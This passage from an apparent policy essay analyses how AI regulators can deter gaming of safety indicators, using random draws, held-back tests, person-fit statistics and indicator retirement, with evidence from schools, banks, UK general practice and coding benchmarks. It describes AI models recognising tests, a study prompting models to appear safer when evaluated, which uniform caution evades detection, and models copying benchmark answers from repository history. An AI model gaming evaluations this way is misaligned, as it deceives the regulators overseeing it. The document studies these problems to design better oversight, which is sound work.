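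c₂ = ½(λe₁ + e₂)²  if task 2 is cheaper for it

The number λ is at least 1. If λ = 1.5, a unit of effort on the costlier task is 50% more burdensome than on the other. The regulator knows λ but not which cost function applies, and considers both equally likely. It wants balanced effort, so its benefit is

(δ × smaller effort + larger effort) / (δ + 1)

where a high δ means that the neglected task matters a great deal.

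If the regulator announces a fixed reward for each unit of measured performance, the same for both tasks, the agent puts all its effort into the easier task. The regulator could correct this by paying λ times as much for the harder task, but it doesn't know which one that is. Offering a choice between two contracts doesn't help either. The contract meant for an agent that finds task 1 harder pays extra for task 1, which makes it even more attractive to an agent that finds task 1 easier. Ederer and colleagues prove that no menu of fixed contracts of this kind can make both types of agent work on both tasks.

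Now let the regulator toss a coin between two payment rules, after committing itself to do so:

w = α + βx₁ + kβx₂

w = α + βx₂ + kβx₁

Here w is the payment, α is a fixed sum, and x₁ and x₂ are measured performance, which is effort plus noise. The favoured task earns β per unit and the other earns kβ, with k between −1 and 1. The agent must choose its effort before the toss.

Write a for the effort on the agent's cheaper task and b for the effort on the costlier one. The expected payments under the two rules differ by β(1 − k)(a − b), so an agent that neglects the costlier task loses a lot if the coin favours that task. An extra dollar is worth more to a risk-averse agent after a bad toss than after a good one. It therefore moves some effort to the costlier task, as a kind of insurance. When the agent works on both tasks, its choice satisfies

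a + λb = β(1 + k) / (1 + λ)

a − b = ln[(λ − k) / (1 − kλ)] / (rβ(1 − k))

where r measures risk aversion. The gap a − b shrinks as r grows, as λ approaches 1, or as the regulator makes the two rules more different by lowering k.

This works only if k is below 1/λ. Otherwise the easier task gives at least as much reward for the effort it takes, even when the coin toss favors the other one, so the agent has no reason to work on the harder task.

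The table applies these equations with λ = 1.5, β = 1 and k = 0, so the task the coin doesn't favour earns nothing. In the first row, the regulator pays the same average reward, 0.5 per unit on each task, without a lottery.

| Scheme | Effort on cheaper task | Effort on costlier task | Total effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Lottery, r = 1 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 |
| Lottery, r = 2 | 0.28 | 0.08 | 0.36 |
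| Lottery, r = 4 | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.34 |
| Lottery, r = 8 | 0.19 | 0.14 | 0.33 |

The lottery gets the agent to work on the neglected task, but the agent does less in total. Gallo and Meyer tested opaque incentives on people in a laboratory and also found less gaming but less total effort. The abstract of their study gives no effect sizes, so it doesn't show how much effort a regulator would lose for a given reduction in gaming. In the model, the regulator can restore total effort by raising β, but the agent then bears more risk and has to be paid for bearing it.

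### When a published rule is better

Because of that extra risk, Ederer and colleagues find that some fixed, published contract beats the lottery in each of these cases:

1. The agent has no useful private information, either because the regulator knows which task it finds cheaper or because both tasks cost it the same.
2. The agent is not risk-averse enough for the lottery to produce any effort on the costlier task, as in the row for r = 1.
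3. Balance is worth too little to the regulator, with δ no greater than λ.

The lottery also does better than a fixed rule in three other situations, provided that balance matters enough. The first is when λ is only slightly above 1, where a fixed rule still leads the agent to put all its effort into one task, although very little is needed to balance it. The second is when the agent is very risk-averse and the measurements have very little noise. The third is when the noise is negligible or nearly identical in both measures, because the regulator then loses little by relying mainly on one of them. In all three, the regulator does almost as well as if it could see which task the agent finds easier. The proofs cover only extreme values, but the paper's numerical solutions for less extreme values suggest the same result.

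The paper's comparison is limited to payments that rise linearly with performance. Ederer and colleagues acknowledge that for any lottery, a more complicated published contract gives the agent the same incentives at lower cost, but they set such contracts aside as too hard to describe and understand. However, an AI regulator already has a simple nonlinear rule that discourages neglect, which is to require every indicator to pass.

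So the best argument for a draw in AI regulation is probably that the regulator can't afford to check everything. Ederer and colleagues note that opacity becomes much more attractive when measurement costs limit the regulator to one measure. Their appendix extends the model to n tasks, of which the regulator draws κ to reward, while each type of agent dislikes one task. Balanced effort then requires at least that

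κ − 1 ≤ (n − 1)/λ

If two of six tasks are drawn, the disliked task must be less than five times as burdensome to the agent as the others. Drawing fewer tasks gives the agent a stronger reason to balance its effort, but also makes the result depend more on noise.

### Whether a large AI developer is risk-averse

The insurance motive disappears if r is zero. Shareholders who own many companies may not care much about one company's bad luck, and a big company can absorb a loss that would ruin a person. The strength of the motive depends on how large the stake is compared with what the company can comfortably lose.

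In the model, the amount an agent would pay to avoid a coin toss between two outcomes that differ by D is

(1/r) × ln cosh(rD/2)

which for small stakes is about rD²/8. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a developer has an r of 1 per billion dollars. To avoid a toss that decides whether it pays a fine of $1 million, the most that California's SB-53 allows for one violation, it would give up $125 beyond the average loss. To avoid a toss over a delayed release that would cost it $1 billion, it would give up about $120 million. A draw that decides only small fines would hardly affect its behaviour, but a draw that decides whether it may release a model could.

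A company's decision-makers may be more cautious than the company itself. English hospital managers could lose their jobs over a bad rating, and an executive whose bonus depends on the regulator's draw has a similar reason to avoid gambling. But a company that expects to fail unless its next model succeeds may welcome a gamble, since its owners can't lose more than they have invested. The right value of r for any actual AI developer is a guess.

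None of this applies to gaming by the model itself, which may recognise whichever test is drawn.

### Drawing two indicators out of six

A draw can also deter a developer that doesn't mind risk, because it lowers the chance that gaming some of the indicators will pay off. Suppose the regulator draws d of n indicators and every drawn one must pass. The developer has falsified g of them and would fail all the others. It passes only if the whole draw falls among the falsified ones, and the chance of this is

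P(g) = C(g, d) / C(n, d)

where C(n, d) is the number of ways to choose d things from n. Six indicators form 15 pairs. If the developer has falsified three, only three of those pairs are safe for it, so it passes 3/15, or 20%, of the time.

| Indicators falsified | One drawn | Two drawn | Three drawn | All six checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33% | 7% | 0% | 0% |
| 3 | 50% | 20% | 5% | 0% |
| 4 | 67% | 40% | 20% | 0% |
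| 5 | 83% | 67% | 50% | 0% |
| 6 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Let B be the value of passing, K(g) the cost of falsifying g indicators, and F the penalty if a developer that has cheated fails. For a developer that cares only about averages, gaming doesn't pay if

P(g) × B < K(g) + (1 − P(g)) × F

and this has to hold for every possible g. When g = n, the chance of passing is 100% and the condition shrinks to B < K(n). Neither the draw nor the penalty then makes any difference, so a developer that can cheaply falsify everything will still do so.

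Now suppose each indicator costs the same amount, c, to falsify, and there is no penalty. If the regulator announces two indicators in advance, the developer cheats whenever B exceeds 2c. If the regulator draws two of six afterwards, the expected gain per falsified indicator is B(g − 1)/30, which is highest when g = 6. The developer will therefore falsify either all six or none, and cheating is profitable only if B exceeds 6c. Drawing two at random deters cheating as much as checking all six would, with a third of the checks.

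The result doesn't hold when one indicator is much harder to falsify than the rest. Suppose passing is worth 100, five indicators cost 5 each to falsify, and the sixth costs 90. If all six must pass, cheating costs 115, more than passing is worth. If the regulator instead draws two at random, the developer can falsify the five cheap ones for 25 and pass 67% of the time, for an average profit of about 42. The penalty for getting caught would have to exceed 125 to deter this. A regulator that has one indicator it trusts most should check that one every time and draw at random from the others.

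In the original version of the example, selective record-keeping alone is enough to pass 40% of the time, because it affects four of the six indicators. The regulator can prevent this by drawing one indicator from the two staged-test measures and one from the other four. Neither selective records nor test recognition would then be enough alone. Routes that affect both test violations and the incident rate, such as a narrow definition of "unauthorised", would succeed 12.5% of the time instead of 7%, which is still far below 40%. But combining test recognition with selective records would still work every time.

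Repeating the draw makes falsification less likely to succeed. If two indicators are drawn each quarter, a developer that has falsified four indicators passes four independent draws only 2.6% of the time, and one that has falsified five passes them about 20% of the time.

An honest developer with a real fault can also escape notice. If only one of six indicators is bad, a random draw of two misses it two times in three, and four draws in a row all miss it 20% of the time. But the regulator raises fewer false alarms by drawing two. With a 5% error rate per indicator, it wrongly stops a safe developer about 10% of the time, compared with 26% when all six must pass.

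The regulator could collect all six values, which would keep its trends intact, and draw only the two that auditors will trace back to the raw logs. Reporting all six costs little extra, because the developer's staff have to log incidents all year whether or not the incident rate is drawn, but verifying the reports costs money.

### Fair notice and equal treatment

People generally expect to know the rules before they are judged by them. Manheim points out that fairness, and sometimes transparency, can be a legal requirement as well as a social one, and that unfair metrics can damage trust even when they achieve their narrow purpose. A developer could reasonably object to a licence decision based on criteria it learned about afterwards.

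Bevan and Hood reply that the workings of a lottery can be completely public without revealing which numbers will come up. They want targets to be "transparent in process and in retrospect but not in real time". In the example, the regulator would publish all six indicators, their thresholds and the odds before the draw, and the result and the evidence behind it afterwards. The developer would know every standard it has to meet but not which ones the regulator was going to check, much as a driver knows the speed limit but not which cameras are working.

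This answers the complaint about notice quite well when the draw selects among published standards. It doesn't justify secret thresholds, because a developer can't deliberately meet a standard it hasn't been told. Random weights fall in between, because the developer knows the possible rules but may plan sensibly for one and be judged by another.

Two equally careless developers can still get different results by luck. Using the same draw for everyone in a given round reduces this problem, though a developer whose one weak indicator is drawn will still feel unfairly treated if its rival's isn't. A regulator could also treat a failure in the draw as grounds for checking all six indicators, and impose penalties only after the full check, so that luck decides who is checked more closely but not who is punished. Limiting the role of luck also has a practical benefit, because managers who come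 to see the results as pure luck may stop trying to improve them.

A developer might also suspect that the regulator rigged the draw. To address this, the regulator can hold the draw in public after the submission deadline, using numbers that neither side controls, such as state lottery results. Ederer and colleagues found in earlier work that a principal does at least as well by choosing the payment rule after seeing performance as by tossing a coin. When the principal chooses, the more lopsided the agent's effort, the less likely its favourite task is to earn the higher reward. But letting the regulator choose would bring back the suspicion of arbitrary choice that a random procedure is meant to remove, so a random draw seems worth the small loss.

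### Leaks, guesses and the case for openness

The longer a regulator uses the same hidden pair of indicators, the more likely the pair is to leak. With only 15 possible pairs, a developer might also be able to work out which one is in use from a few rounds of passes and failures. Drawing a new pair at random after each deadline is much safer, because nobody can leak the choice before it is made, and earlier draws don't help predict the next one.

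This last point holds only if the regulator draws from all six indicators every year. For variety, it might exclude the two it used last year. The developer would then know that this year's pair must come from the remaining four, and by falsifying those four it could pass every time instead of 40% of the time.

Computer security experts have a more general objection to secrecy, which *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (Hall, Mundahl and Park, 2025) applies to AI. In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher system should stay secure even if the enemy captures it. Security researchers have since come to distrust any system that relies on hiding how it works. Hall and colleagues accept that hiding a good design can make an attack harder, but they argue that relying on secrecy gives people a false sense of safety and that a hidden system doesn't benefit from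 outsiders finding its flaws.

For a regulator, those outsiders might be researchers who notice that an indicator has stopped tracking the risk, or employees who know how their company would fake it. They can't help if the indicators are secret. The regulator can avoid most of this problem by publishing the pool of indicators and hiding only the draw. Modern encryption works in a similar way, since everyone may study the method and only the key is secret. Here the draw serves as the key, and it isn't made until the developer can no longer use the result.

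Test tasks are harder to disclose safely than indicators. A developer that knows "halt time" is an indicator can do little except halt its agents faster or cheat in ways the regulator has already considered, but a developer that has all 5,000 test tasks can train on them. Some lasting secrecy therefore seems unavoidable, though the regulator can limit the drawbacks. Security researchers often report a flaw to the company privately and publish it after a delay, which gives the company time to fix it. Similarly, evaluators could let independent experts examine the hidden tasks, and could publish the drawn tasks after each round, as long as they keep writing new ones.

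### Secrecy in bank stress tests

American bank regulators have combined public and secret measurement on a large scale. Every year the Federal Reserve publishes a new hypothetical crisis, such as a deep recession with a crash in house prices, and estimates how much capital each large bank would lose. That estimate helps determine how much capital the bank must hold. For a long time the Federal Reserve kept important details of its loss models confidential, partly so that banks couldn't tailor their assets to them.

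The economists Yaron Leitner and Basil Williams questioned that reasoning in *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests*. In their theory, secrecy deters gaming, but a bank that can't tell whether an investment will make it fail the test may also avoid investments that would benefit society. Secrecy is worse than revealing the model if the regulator can choose the pass mark and is sufficiently uncertain about the bank's characteristics. An AI developer that didn't know how its regulator measured risk might likewise hold back a useful and safe product. This problem applies mainly to hidden models and thresholds, because a developer can check its product against every standard in a public pool before releasing it.

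The objection about fair notice has also affected the Federal Reserve's stress tests. In December 2024 banking trade groups sued the Fed, arguing that it had to let the public comment on its models and scenarios. In October 2025 the Fed proposed to publish the models and invite comments on them, and it also released draft scenarios for 2026. It adopted final scenarios in February 2026 and kept the banks' existing stress-test capital requirements until 2027 so that it could first consider the comments on its models.

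Earlier tests used banks' balance sheets from the end of December, and the Federal Reserve normally published the scenario the following February, when it was too late for a bank to rearrange its assets. A draft published in October gives banks time to do so, unless the regulator also moves the balance-sheet date to before the draft comes out. An AI regulator that wants public comments on its test scenarios can avoid the same problem by requiring developers to hand over the finished model and the year's logs before it publishes the draft.

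## Spotting a gamed indicator and replacing it

Random draws slow gaming down, but a developer keeps learning about any indicator that stays in use. The regulator also has to notice when an indicator stops tracking the risk and replace it. Five warning signs can help, listed here from strongest to weakest: a gap between published and held-back indicators, values bunched just past a threshold, correlations that break down, sudden saturation, and improbable answer patterns. This order is a judgment based on how many innocent explanations each sign has and how well researchers have tested it.

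### Comparing published and held-back indicators

A held-back indicator measures the same risk as a published one, but the developer doesn't see it or train against it. If both improve, the risk has probably fallen. If only the published one improves, the developer has either gamed it or fixed a weakness so narrow that other tests don't detect the improvement. In both cases, the published value overstates safety.

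Suppose the invented developer's rate of unauthorised actions in published tests falls from 8% of runs to 2% within a year. In a held-back set of tests, the rate falls only from 9% to 8%. The gap between the two improvements is

(8 − 2) − (9 − 8) = 5 percentage points

Comparing improvements instead of levels accounts for one set of tests being harder than the other. If each of the four rates comes from 500 runs, the gap has a standard error of about 2.2 points, so chance is unlikely to explain it. With 100 runs each, the standard error is 5 points and the gap could easily be noise.

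The comparison can't expose a model that recognises tests, because such a model will behave well in the held-back tests too. The held-back indicator also becomes less reliable if a developer receives its exact value after every round, because the developer can use that value to choose between versions of a model. The regulator can slow this down by announcing only whether the gap exceeded a limit set in advance.

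Held-back indicators roughly double the cost of testing. The regulator should treat a gap between the held-back and published indicators only as a reason to investigate or replace the published one, not as grounds for a penalty, so that developers have fair notice.

### A school district that changed its test

Some of the most detailed evidence on such gaps comes from American schools. In *The Effects of High-Stakes Testing On Achievement*, Koretz, Linn and colleagues (1991) studied third-grade pupils in a large, poor urban district. The district used one commercial test, called Test C in the study, until 1986 and then switched to another, Test B. Both were ordinary multiple-choice tests, and people in the district believed the results had serious consequences.

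In 1990 the researchers gave the old test to 840 pupils in 36 schools, where its results no longer had consequences. Scores are given in school years of ten months, so 3.7 is the national median for a third-grader in spring.

| Mathematics test | Year | Median school's score |
|---|---|---|
| Test C, last year in official use | 1986 | 4.25 |
| Test B, first year in official use | 1987 | 3.7 |
| Test B, fourth year in official use | 1990 | 4.3 |
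| Test C, given by the researchers | 1990 | 3.83 |
| The same results on newer national norms | 1990 | 3.7 |

The score fell by more than five months when the district switched, but the drop had several causes. Pupils and teachers didn't know the new test, and its publisher had set the national norms seven years later, when they were harder to meet. The re-run of Test C is better evidence because it used the same test and norms as in 1986, and its result was about four months lower. The schools' ethnic make-up had barely changed on average, so Koretz and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to the end of preparation for that test.

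The new test then also became inflated. By 1990 the median school scored six months higher on Test B than on Test C, which had comparable norms. The Test C score of 3.7 was the same as the first-year score on Test B, so the entire rise on Test B may have been inflation, although the two tests use quite different scales and the exact match could be a coincidence. Scores on Test B rose fastest between the first and second years, which suggests that a new measure is most trustworthy when it is first introduced.

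Some schools had gaps much larger than the median. Five of the 36 scored at least a year lower on Test C than on Test B, and one scored more than three years lower. A regulator that compares only industry averages could likewise miss the developer that games the indicators most.

In reading, by contrast, the median fell by eight months at the switch and hardly recovered, yet by 1990 the median school scored about the same on both tests. Much of the original drop may therefore have come from differences between the tests. To estimate inflation, a regulator has to apply the old and new measures to the same developers at the same time, because a before-and-after comparison can greatly overstate or understate it.

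The study also shows how a held-back indicator can miss gaming. Koretz and colleagues gave some pupils a parallel form of Test B, with different questions in the same style, and the results were within a month of the official ones. This ruled out a lack of motivation as the main reason for low scores on unofficial tests, but a second version of the same test would therefore have revealed no inflation. The researchers then wrote a test that covered the same content with open-ended questions and questions with several correct answers, and adjusted for its difficulty using pupils in two other districts. Pupils scored seven months lower on this test than on Test B in mathematics, and three months lower in reading.

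Fresh tasks from the same template can detect an AI model that memorised the published ones, but not one that learned to behave well whenever that template appears. Some held-back tests should therefore cover the same behaviour in a different format, such as long tasks in a copy of a real company's systems instead of short scripted scenarios.

*Source of Lake Wobegon*, a critique of research on test-score inflation, objects that Koretz and colleagues did not identify the district or the tests in their study. Other researchers therefore can't check the results directly. The team had promised confidentiality because the research was politically risky, and one district withdrew weeks before they were due to test there. Their findings are also preliminary and cover one grade in one district.

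### Bunching, broken correlations and saturation

When developers aim for a threshold, their values cluster just past it. Suppose 14 reported monitoring shares from several developers and years lie within one percentage point of a 90% threshold. If nobody was aiming for the threshold, about seven should be on each side, and the probability of 12 or more on the passing side would be only 0.65%.

Bunching shows that developers respond to the threshold, but they can do so honestly. A company may improve its monitoring until it reaches 90% and then spend its money elsewhere. The regulator can check whether a developer manipulated its figure by recalculating the share from the raw logs. The value should stay about the same if the developer only stopped improving, but it should usually be worse if the developer picked its best week or adjusted its records. Bunching also takes many values to detect,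 so a regulator with one annual figure from each of a few developers won't see it.

Gaming can break a correlation between indicators. If developers with few test violations once tended to have low incident rates, and this is no longer true, the tests may have stopped measuring what happens in real use. But correlation estimates are noisy, so the regulator would need about 48 models from before the change and 48 from after it to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 0.6 to 0.1. A correlation can also weaken without gaming, for example when every model has improved and their scores now differ very little. The regulator should examine new correlations as carefully as lost ones, because selective record-keeping can make unrelated indicators move together.

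Saturation is even weaker evidence of gaming. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, defines it as the loss of a test's ability to separate the models of interest. This often happens near the maximum score but can happen below it. The survey cites an analysis of 60 widely used benchmarks in which 29 were highly saturated, 14 of them very highly. Many of these may have saturated because models really improved. A sudden jump in a score is more suspicious if scores on other tests of the same ability don't improve.

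Saturation is a good reason to replace an indicator, whatever the cause, because its scores no longer distinguish between developers. A benchmark's age is a poor guide to when it will saturate. In the same analysis, 54.5% of benchmarks older than five years were saturated, compared with 42.9% of those younger than two. A regulator that relied only on fixed end dates would keep many young benchmarks that were already saturated.

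### Improbable answer patterns

The last warning sign is a model passing hard questions while failing easy ones on a single test, even if its total score looks normal. Examiners use person-fit statistics to find patterns like this in people who cheat or answer carelessly, and Fonseca Rivera and colleagues applied one of these statistics to language models.

The method starts from the item response equation, which gives each question a probability P that a model of the estimated ability will pass. Let x be 1 if the model passes and 0 if it fails. The log-likelihood of the whole pattern is

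l = Σ [x ln P + (1 − x) ln(1 − P)]

This number falls whenever the model does something improbable. The person-fit statistic compares it with the average E and standard deviation S that l would have if the model answered according to the equation:

l_z = (l − E) / S

Suppose a test has ten easy questions (P = 0.9) and ten hard ones (P = 0.1). One model scores ten by answering nine easy questions and one hard one correctly, and its l_z is 0. Another also scores ten, but with six easy questions and four hard ones, and its l_z is −4.5.

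To imitate gaming, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues gave models 196 harmful requests from HarmBench and told each model that it was being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible. The extra caution applied to every request in some runs, and in others only to the model's weakest category of harm or only when a certain phrase appeared. The researchers call all of this sandbagging, although the word usually means deliberately doing badly on a test of ability, and here the models made themselves look safer than they normally are.

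The researchers set the cutoff at an l_z of −0.87, which wrongly flags 10% of ordinary models. They worded the instruction three ways: plainly, with a persona and with an incentive.

| Where the model was extra cautious | Runs | Caught | Range across the three wordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest category only | 31 | 90% | 80–100% |
| Only when the phrase appeared | 30 | 97% | 90–100% |
| Every request | 31 | 35% | 18–70% |

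Person-fit misses most uniform caution because a model that is more careful everywhere looks like an ordinary model with a higher safety ability. A second check, which compares the model's ability on a 40-question test with its historical score, caught 84% of the uniform runs. The two checks together caught 94–97% in every condition. The second check works only if the historical score is truthful, which it isn't for a model that has acted this way since its first test. When a developer releases a new version, a large shift may also be a real improvement.

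A third check can reveal whether the developer is still serving the model that evaluators tested. The researchers correctly identified 13 of 14 models by comparing their answers to 500 chosen questions with earlier answers from the same models. One model available online gave answers that differed from those it had given two months earlier on 33.6% of TruthfulQA questions, when about 2% would have been normal. Someone had probably changed the model or the way it ran without changing its name. A regulator could use this check against a developer that submits a specially cautious version for testing and sells a different one.

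The detection rates come from small samples. Each combination of wording and condition had only ten or eleven runs, so a result of eight out of ten is compatible with a true rate between about 49% and 94%. The gaming was also naive, because the models followed an instruction and had not been trained to avoid detection. A developer that knows each question's difficulty could train its model to improve in a plausible order.

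Even at these rates, a flag doesn't prove gaming. If 5 of 100 models are selectively cautious and the check catches 80% of them, it flags four of them, along with nine or ten honest models. The regulator should therefore respond to a flag with another test, not a penalty. Person-fit also works only on tests with many separate questions, so it can't be used to check halt time, the incident rate or overdue findings.

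### What happens after an indicator is retired

Evidence from British general practice suggests that retiring an indicator can do harm, even when a regulator has good reason to distrust it. From 2004, the Quality and Outcomes Framework paid practices for meeting targets, such as controlling the blood pressure of a certain share of their patients.

In 2014 the framework stopped paying for 12 indicators. *Quality of Care in the United Kingdom after Removal of Financial Incentives* (Minchin and colleagues, 2018) followed 2,819 English practices with more than 20 million patients. All 12 indicators fell in the first year, while six that still earned payment barely changed. The largest fall, 62.3 percentage points, was in recorded lifestyle advice for patients with high blood pressure. Thyroid testing fell by 12.1 points and cholesterol control in heart patients by 10.7.

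The size of the fall depended partly on how the data reached the record. Staff have to note down lifestyle advice themselves, so some of the 62-point drop probably reflects less note-taking rather than less advice. Laboratory results enter the record automatically, so a fall in those indicators suggests that practices also changed the care they gave.

Scotland abolished the whole scheme in 2016, while England kept it. *Estimated impact from the withdrawal of primary care financial incentives* (Morales, Minchin and colleagues, 2023) compared the two countries and found that 12 of 16 Scottish indicators had fallen after a year. After three years, recorded care planning for serious mental illness was 40.2 points lower than expected, and blood pressure control for various groups was 12.7 to 18.5 points lower. Flu vaccination showed no significant difference by then.

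*Effect of UK Quality and Outcomes Framework pay-for-performance programme*, a review by Ho, Mercer and colleagues (2025), compares the effects of starting payment with those of ending it. It gives the changes in percentage points, relative to the earlier trend.

| Change | Indicators at one year | Median effect after one year | Median effect after three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment begins | 83 | +6.1 | +0.7 |
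| Payment ends | 31 | −10.7 | −12.8 |
| Never paid for | 19 | 0.0 | −1.9 |

These groups contain different indicators. For 14 kinds of indicator with data on both the start and end of payment, the median gain three years after payment began was 1.4 points, and the median loss three years after it ended was 3.9 points. Ending payment for an indicator may therefore leave performance lower than if nobody had ever paid for it.

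A fall in measured performance after an indicator is retired is therefore weaker evidence of past gaming than it might seem from the school study. Part of the fall comes from false results no longer being recorded, and part from people no longer doing real work. If the regulator retired halt time and the figure then doubled, the earlier value might have been false, or the developer might have stopped practising. Automatically recorded data can help distinguish between these explanations.

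The regulator can retire one measure of a safeguard and keep using another. Morales and colleagues cite an earlier study in which eight indicators held steady for years after payment ended. For seven of them, practices still earned money for a related result. For instance, practices were no longer paid for measuring heart patients' blood pressure, but they were still paid for controlling it, which requires measuring it. If an AI regulator retires halt drills, it could likewise keep judging developers on how quickly they halt agents in real incidents. It could also leave retired indicators in the annual random draw with a small chance of selection, so that neglecting them still carries some risk.

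### Two coding benchmarks dropped within five months

AI developers have recently had to retire measures of their own. In SWE-bench Verified, models try to fix problems taken from real open-source software, and each fix is checked by running tests. OpenAI helped create it as an improved version of an earlier set, but stopped using it in February 2026. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* explains the decision.

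Progress had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. To find out whether the models or the tasks were responsible, OpenAI audited the 27.6% of tasks that models often failed. At least 59.4% of the audited tasks, or 16% of the whole set, had tests that rejected correct solutions. A model that solved every task correctly but couldn't guess what the faulty tests required would score at most about 84%. The apparent slowdown near 81% was therefore weak evidence that models had stopped improving.

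The second problem was contamination, meaning that models had seen test material in training. The tasks come from public software that many developers use to train models, and the frontier models that OpenAI checked could reproduce original human-written fixes.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. It withdrew that recommendation in July, after an audit led it to estimate that about 30% of the tasks were broken (*Separating signal from noise*). According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, many of the tasks were too strict, too vague or misleading. Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the software's stored history of changes.

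These cases combine three problems that need different remedies.

| Problem | Effect on the score | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The model saw the tasks in training | Too high | Write new tasks |
| Tests reject correct solutions | Too low | Repair or delete the tasks and recalculate old scores |
| The model can find the answer during the test | Too high | Close off the source and repeat the test |

*SWE-bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports a separate audit in which 15–24% of the tasks were unsolvable as written. Some tests required the exact names the original programmers had used in their code, which a model could only guess or remember. Success on such a task is evidence of contamination, so an evaluator may want to study the faulty tasks before deleting them.

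On a suite of dangerous tasks, a lower score looks safer, so faulty tests that wrongly reduce a model's score make it appear less dangerous to a regulator than it is. Replacing the suite because of suspected leaks, without checking the tasks for faults, could leave this error in place.

The replacement, SWE-bench Pro, failed quickly, and both audits of it came after people had started relying on it. The LessWrong author told its maintainers about the faults but got no reply. So a regulator should audit a new indicator before adopting it and make someone responsible for correcting it. That person shouldn't work for a developer whose models the indicator is used to assess. OpenAI had this conflict of interest, though it published its findings, which let others compare their own results with them.

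### A schedule for replacement

A regulator can write the rules for replacing indicators before it needs them. Issues in Science and Technology describes a precedent in American guidance on AI-enabled medical devices, which requires a plan, submitted in advance, of how a system will change and how each change will be validated. For indicators, the procedure could be:

1. Give each indicator a sunset clause when adopting it, with an independent review before the end date.
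2. Publish triggers for earlier retirement. These could include a large gap from a held-back indicator, a leading indicator that improves while its lagging partner doesn't, top scores too close to separate, a proven leak, or a high share of faulty items.
3. When a trigger is reached, find the cause before choosing the remedy. Issues in Science and Technology also advises asking which assumption made the failed measure look adequate, because its replacement may rest on the same one.
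4. Stagger the end dates, so that a few indicators leave at a time and no safeguard goes unmeasured.
5. Keep a reserve of audited indicators and unused test items. Without one, the regulator has to choose between keeping a broken measure and adopting an untested one.

Fixed rules also restrain the regulator, which might otherwise drop an indicator because its results were embarrassing or because developers lobbied against it.

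Suppose the regulator expands its set to twelve indicators and replaces three every year. Each letter in the table stands for three indicators.

| Year | Groups in use | Indicators shared with year 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C, D | 12 |
| 2 | B, C, D, E | 9 |
| 3 | C, D, E, F | 6 |
| 4 | D, E, F, G | 3 |
| 5 | E, F, G, H | 0 |

With 12 indicators and three replaced each year, no indicator lasts more than four years, and nine carry over from each year to the next. In general, with n indicators and m replaced each year, the longest life is n/m years and n − m carry over. Replacing six a year would cut the longest life to two years, but only six would carry over, and the work of designing and auditing new indicators would double.

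Whether four years is short enough depends on how quickly developers learn to game an indicator. If this takes g years, the number that they can game at any time is

3 × (4 − g)

With g = 3, only three of the twelve are vulnerable, but with g = 1, nine are. The school district's mathematics scores rose most between the first and second years of the new test, so a four-year limit alone would probably have prevented little of the inflation there. The limit would have to be combined with hidden test items and outside data.

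Choosing the three indicators to retire at random would keep the developer from knowing which ones are about to expire, so it couldn't neglect them in their final year. But some indicators would stay too long, since each would have a 32% chance of remaining after four rounds. It seems better to give each indicator a fixed end date and a small chance of being selected after retirement.

Early retirements complicate the schedule by increasing turnover. If three indicators are due to leave in a year and triggers remove four more, only five carry over. To limit the turnover, the regulator could keep some of those four in the set for another year without using them in the decision.

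Held-back indicators make good replacements because the regulator already has several years of values from before anyone could train against them. But whenever the regulator publishes one, it has to design a new indicator to hold back.

### Tests that are always new

Test items can change much faster than indicators. The indicator can remain "success at dangerous autonomous tasks" while the tasks differ in every round. *Benchmarking is Broken* (Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues, October 2025) proposed running AI tests this way, modeled on university entrance exams.

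The testing system PeerBench keeps questions secret until the test begins and runs every model in the same sealed environment. After each round it retires a fixed share of the questions and adds new ones. Researchers may study the retired questions, but nobody can use them for a new score. Before a round, the people who write the questions publish a hash of them, a short code calculated from the text. If anyone later changes a question, the code no longer matches. A random sample of questions then becomes public so that others can check their quality and look for leaks.

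The sealed environment matters because a developer can log any task that evaluators send to a model running on the developer's own computers. Once evaluators have used a task this way, it is no longer secret and no longer belongs in the reserve.

PeerBench has a working prototype, but the paper is a position paper and doesn't measure how much gaming the system prevents. Wohnig and colleagues acknowledge that PeerBench takes more initial effort than an ordinary benchmark. They also criticise LiveBench, a benchmark with regularly updated questions, for depending on one central team. PeerBench spreads the work among many contributors and gives more weight to those with a good record, so it must detect contributors who collude with developers.

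The size of the reserve depends mainly on how many tasks each round uses up. The pool of 5,000 tasks from the earlier example would last more than twelve years if all developers faced the same 100 tasks each quarter. If ten developers each received a different 100, it would last 15 months. If 30% of the tasks were broken, as OpenAI estimated for SWE-bench Pro, the first period would shrink to just under nine years and the second to about ten months.

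The way evaluators choose new questions can favour some developers. Wohnig and colleagues criticise Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very hard questions, because its organisers kept only questions that five particular models had failed. Those models then scored worse than equally able models not used in the selection. A regulator would be similarly unfair to one developer if it refreshed a saturated safety test with tasks on which that developer's agents had recently misbehaved. It can avoid this by choosing tasks before running any model on them, or by using equal numbers of failures from every developer.

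## Keeping a trend when the measures change

Replacing indicators and test items makes gaming harder, but it also makes scores harder to compare over time. If the invented developer's task score falls from 50 to 40 in the year the regulator changes the tasks, the agents may have become less dangerous, or the new tasks may be harder. Linking solves this by putting scores from the old and new measures on one scale. It requires anchors, which are test items, indicators or models that evaluators measure under both versions.

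### The reading anomaly of 1986

The US National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP) has tested national samples of pupils since 1969. In 1986 the reading scores of 9- and 17-year-olds seemed to have fallen steeply in two years, while those of 13-year-olds had risen slightly. *Drop in Scores On Reading Test Baffles Experts* (Rothman, 1988) reports that NAEP's director called the drops unbelievable. His staff asked test publishers and state officials about other tests and found no similar decline.

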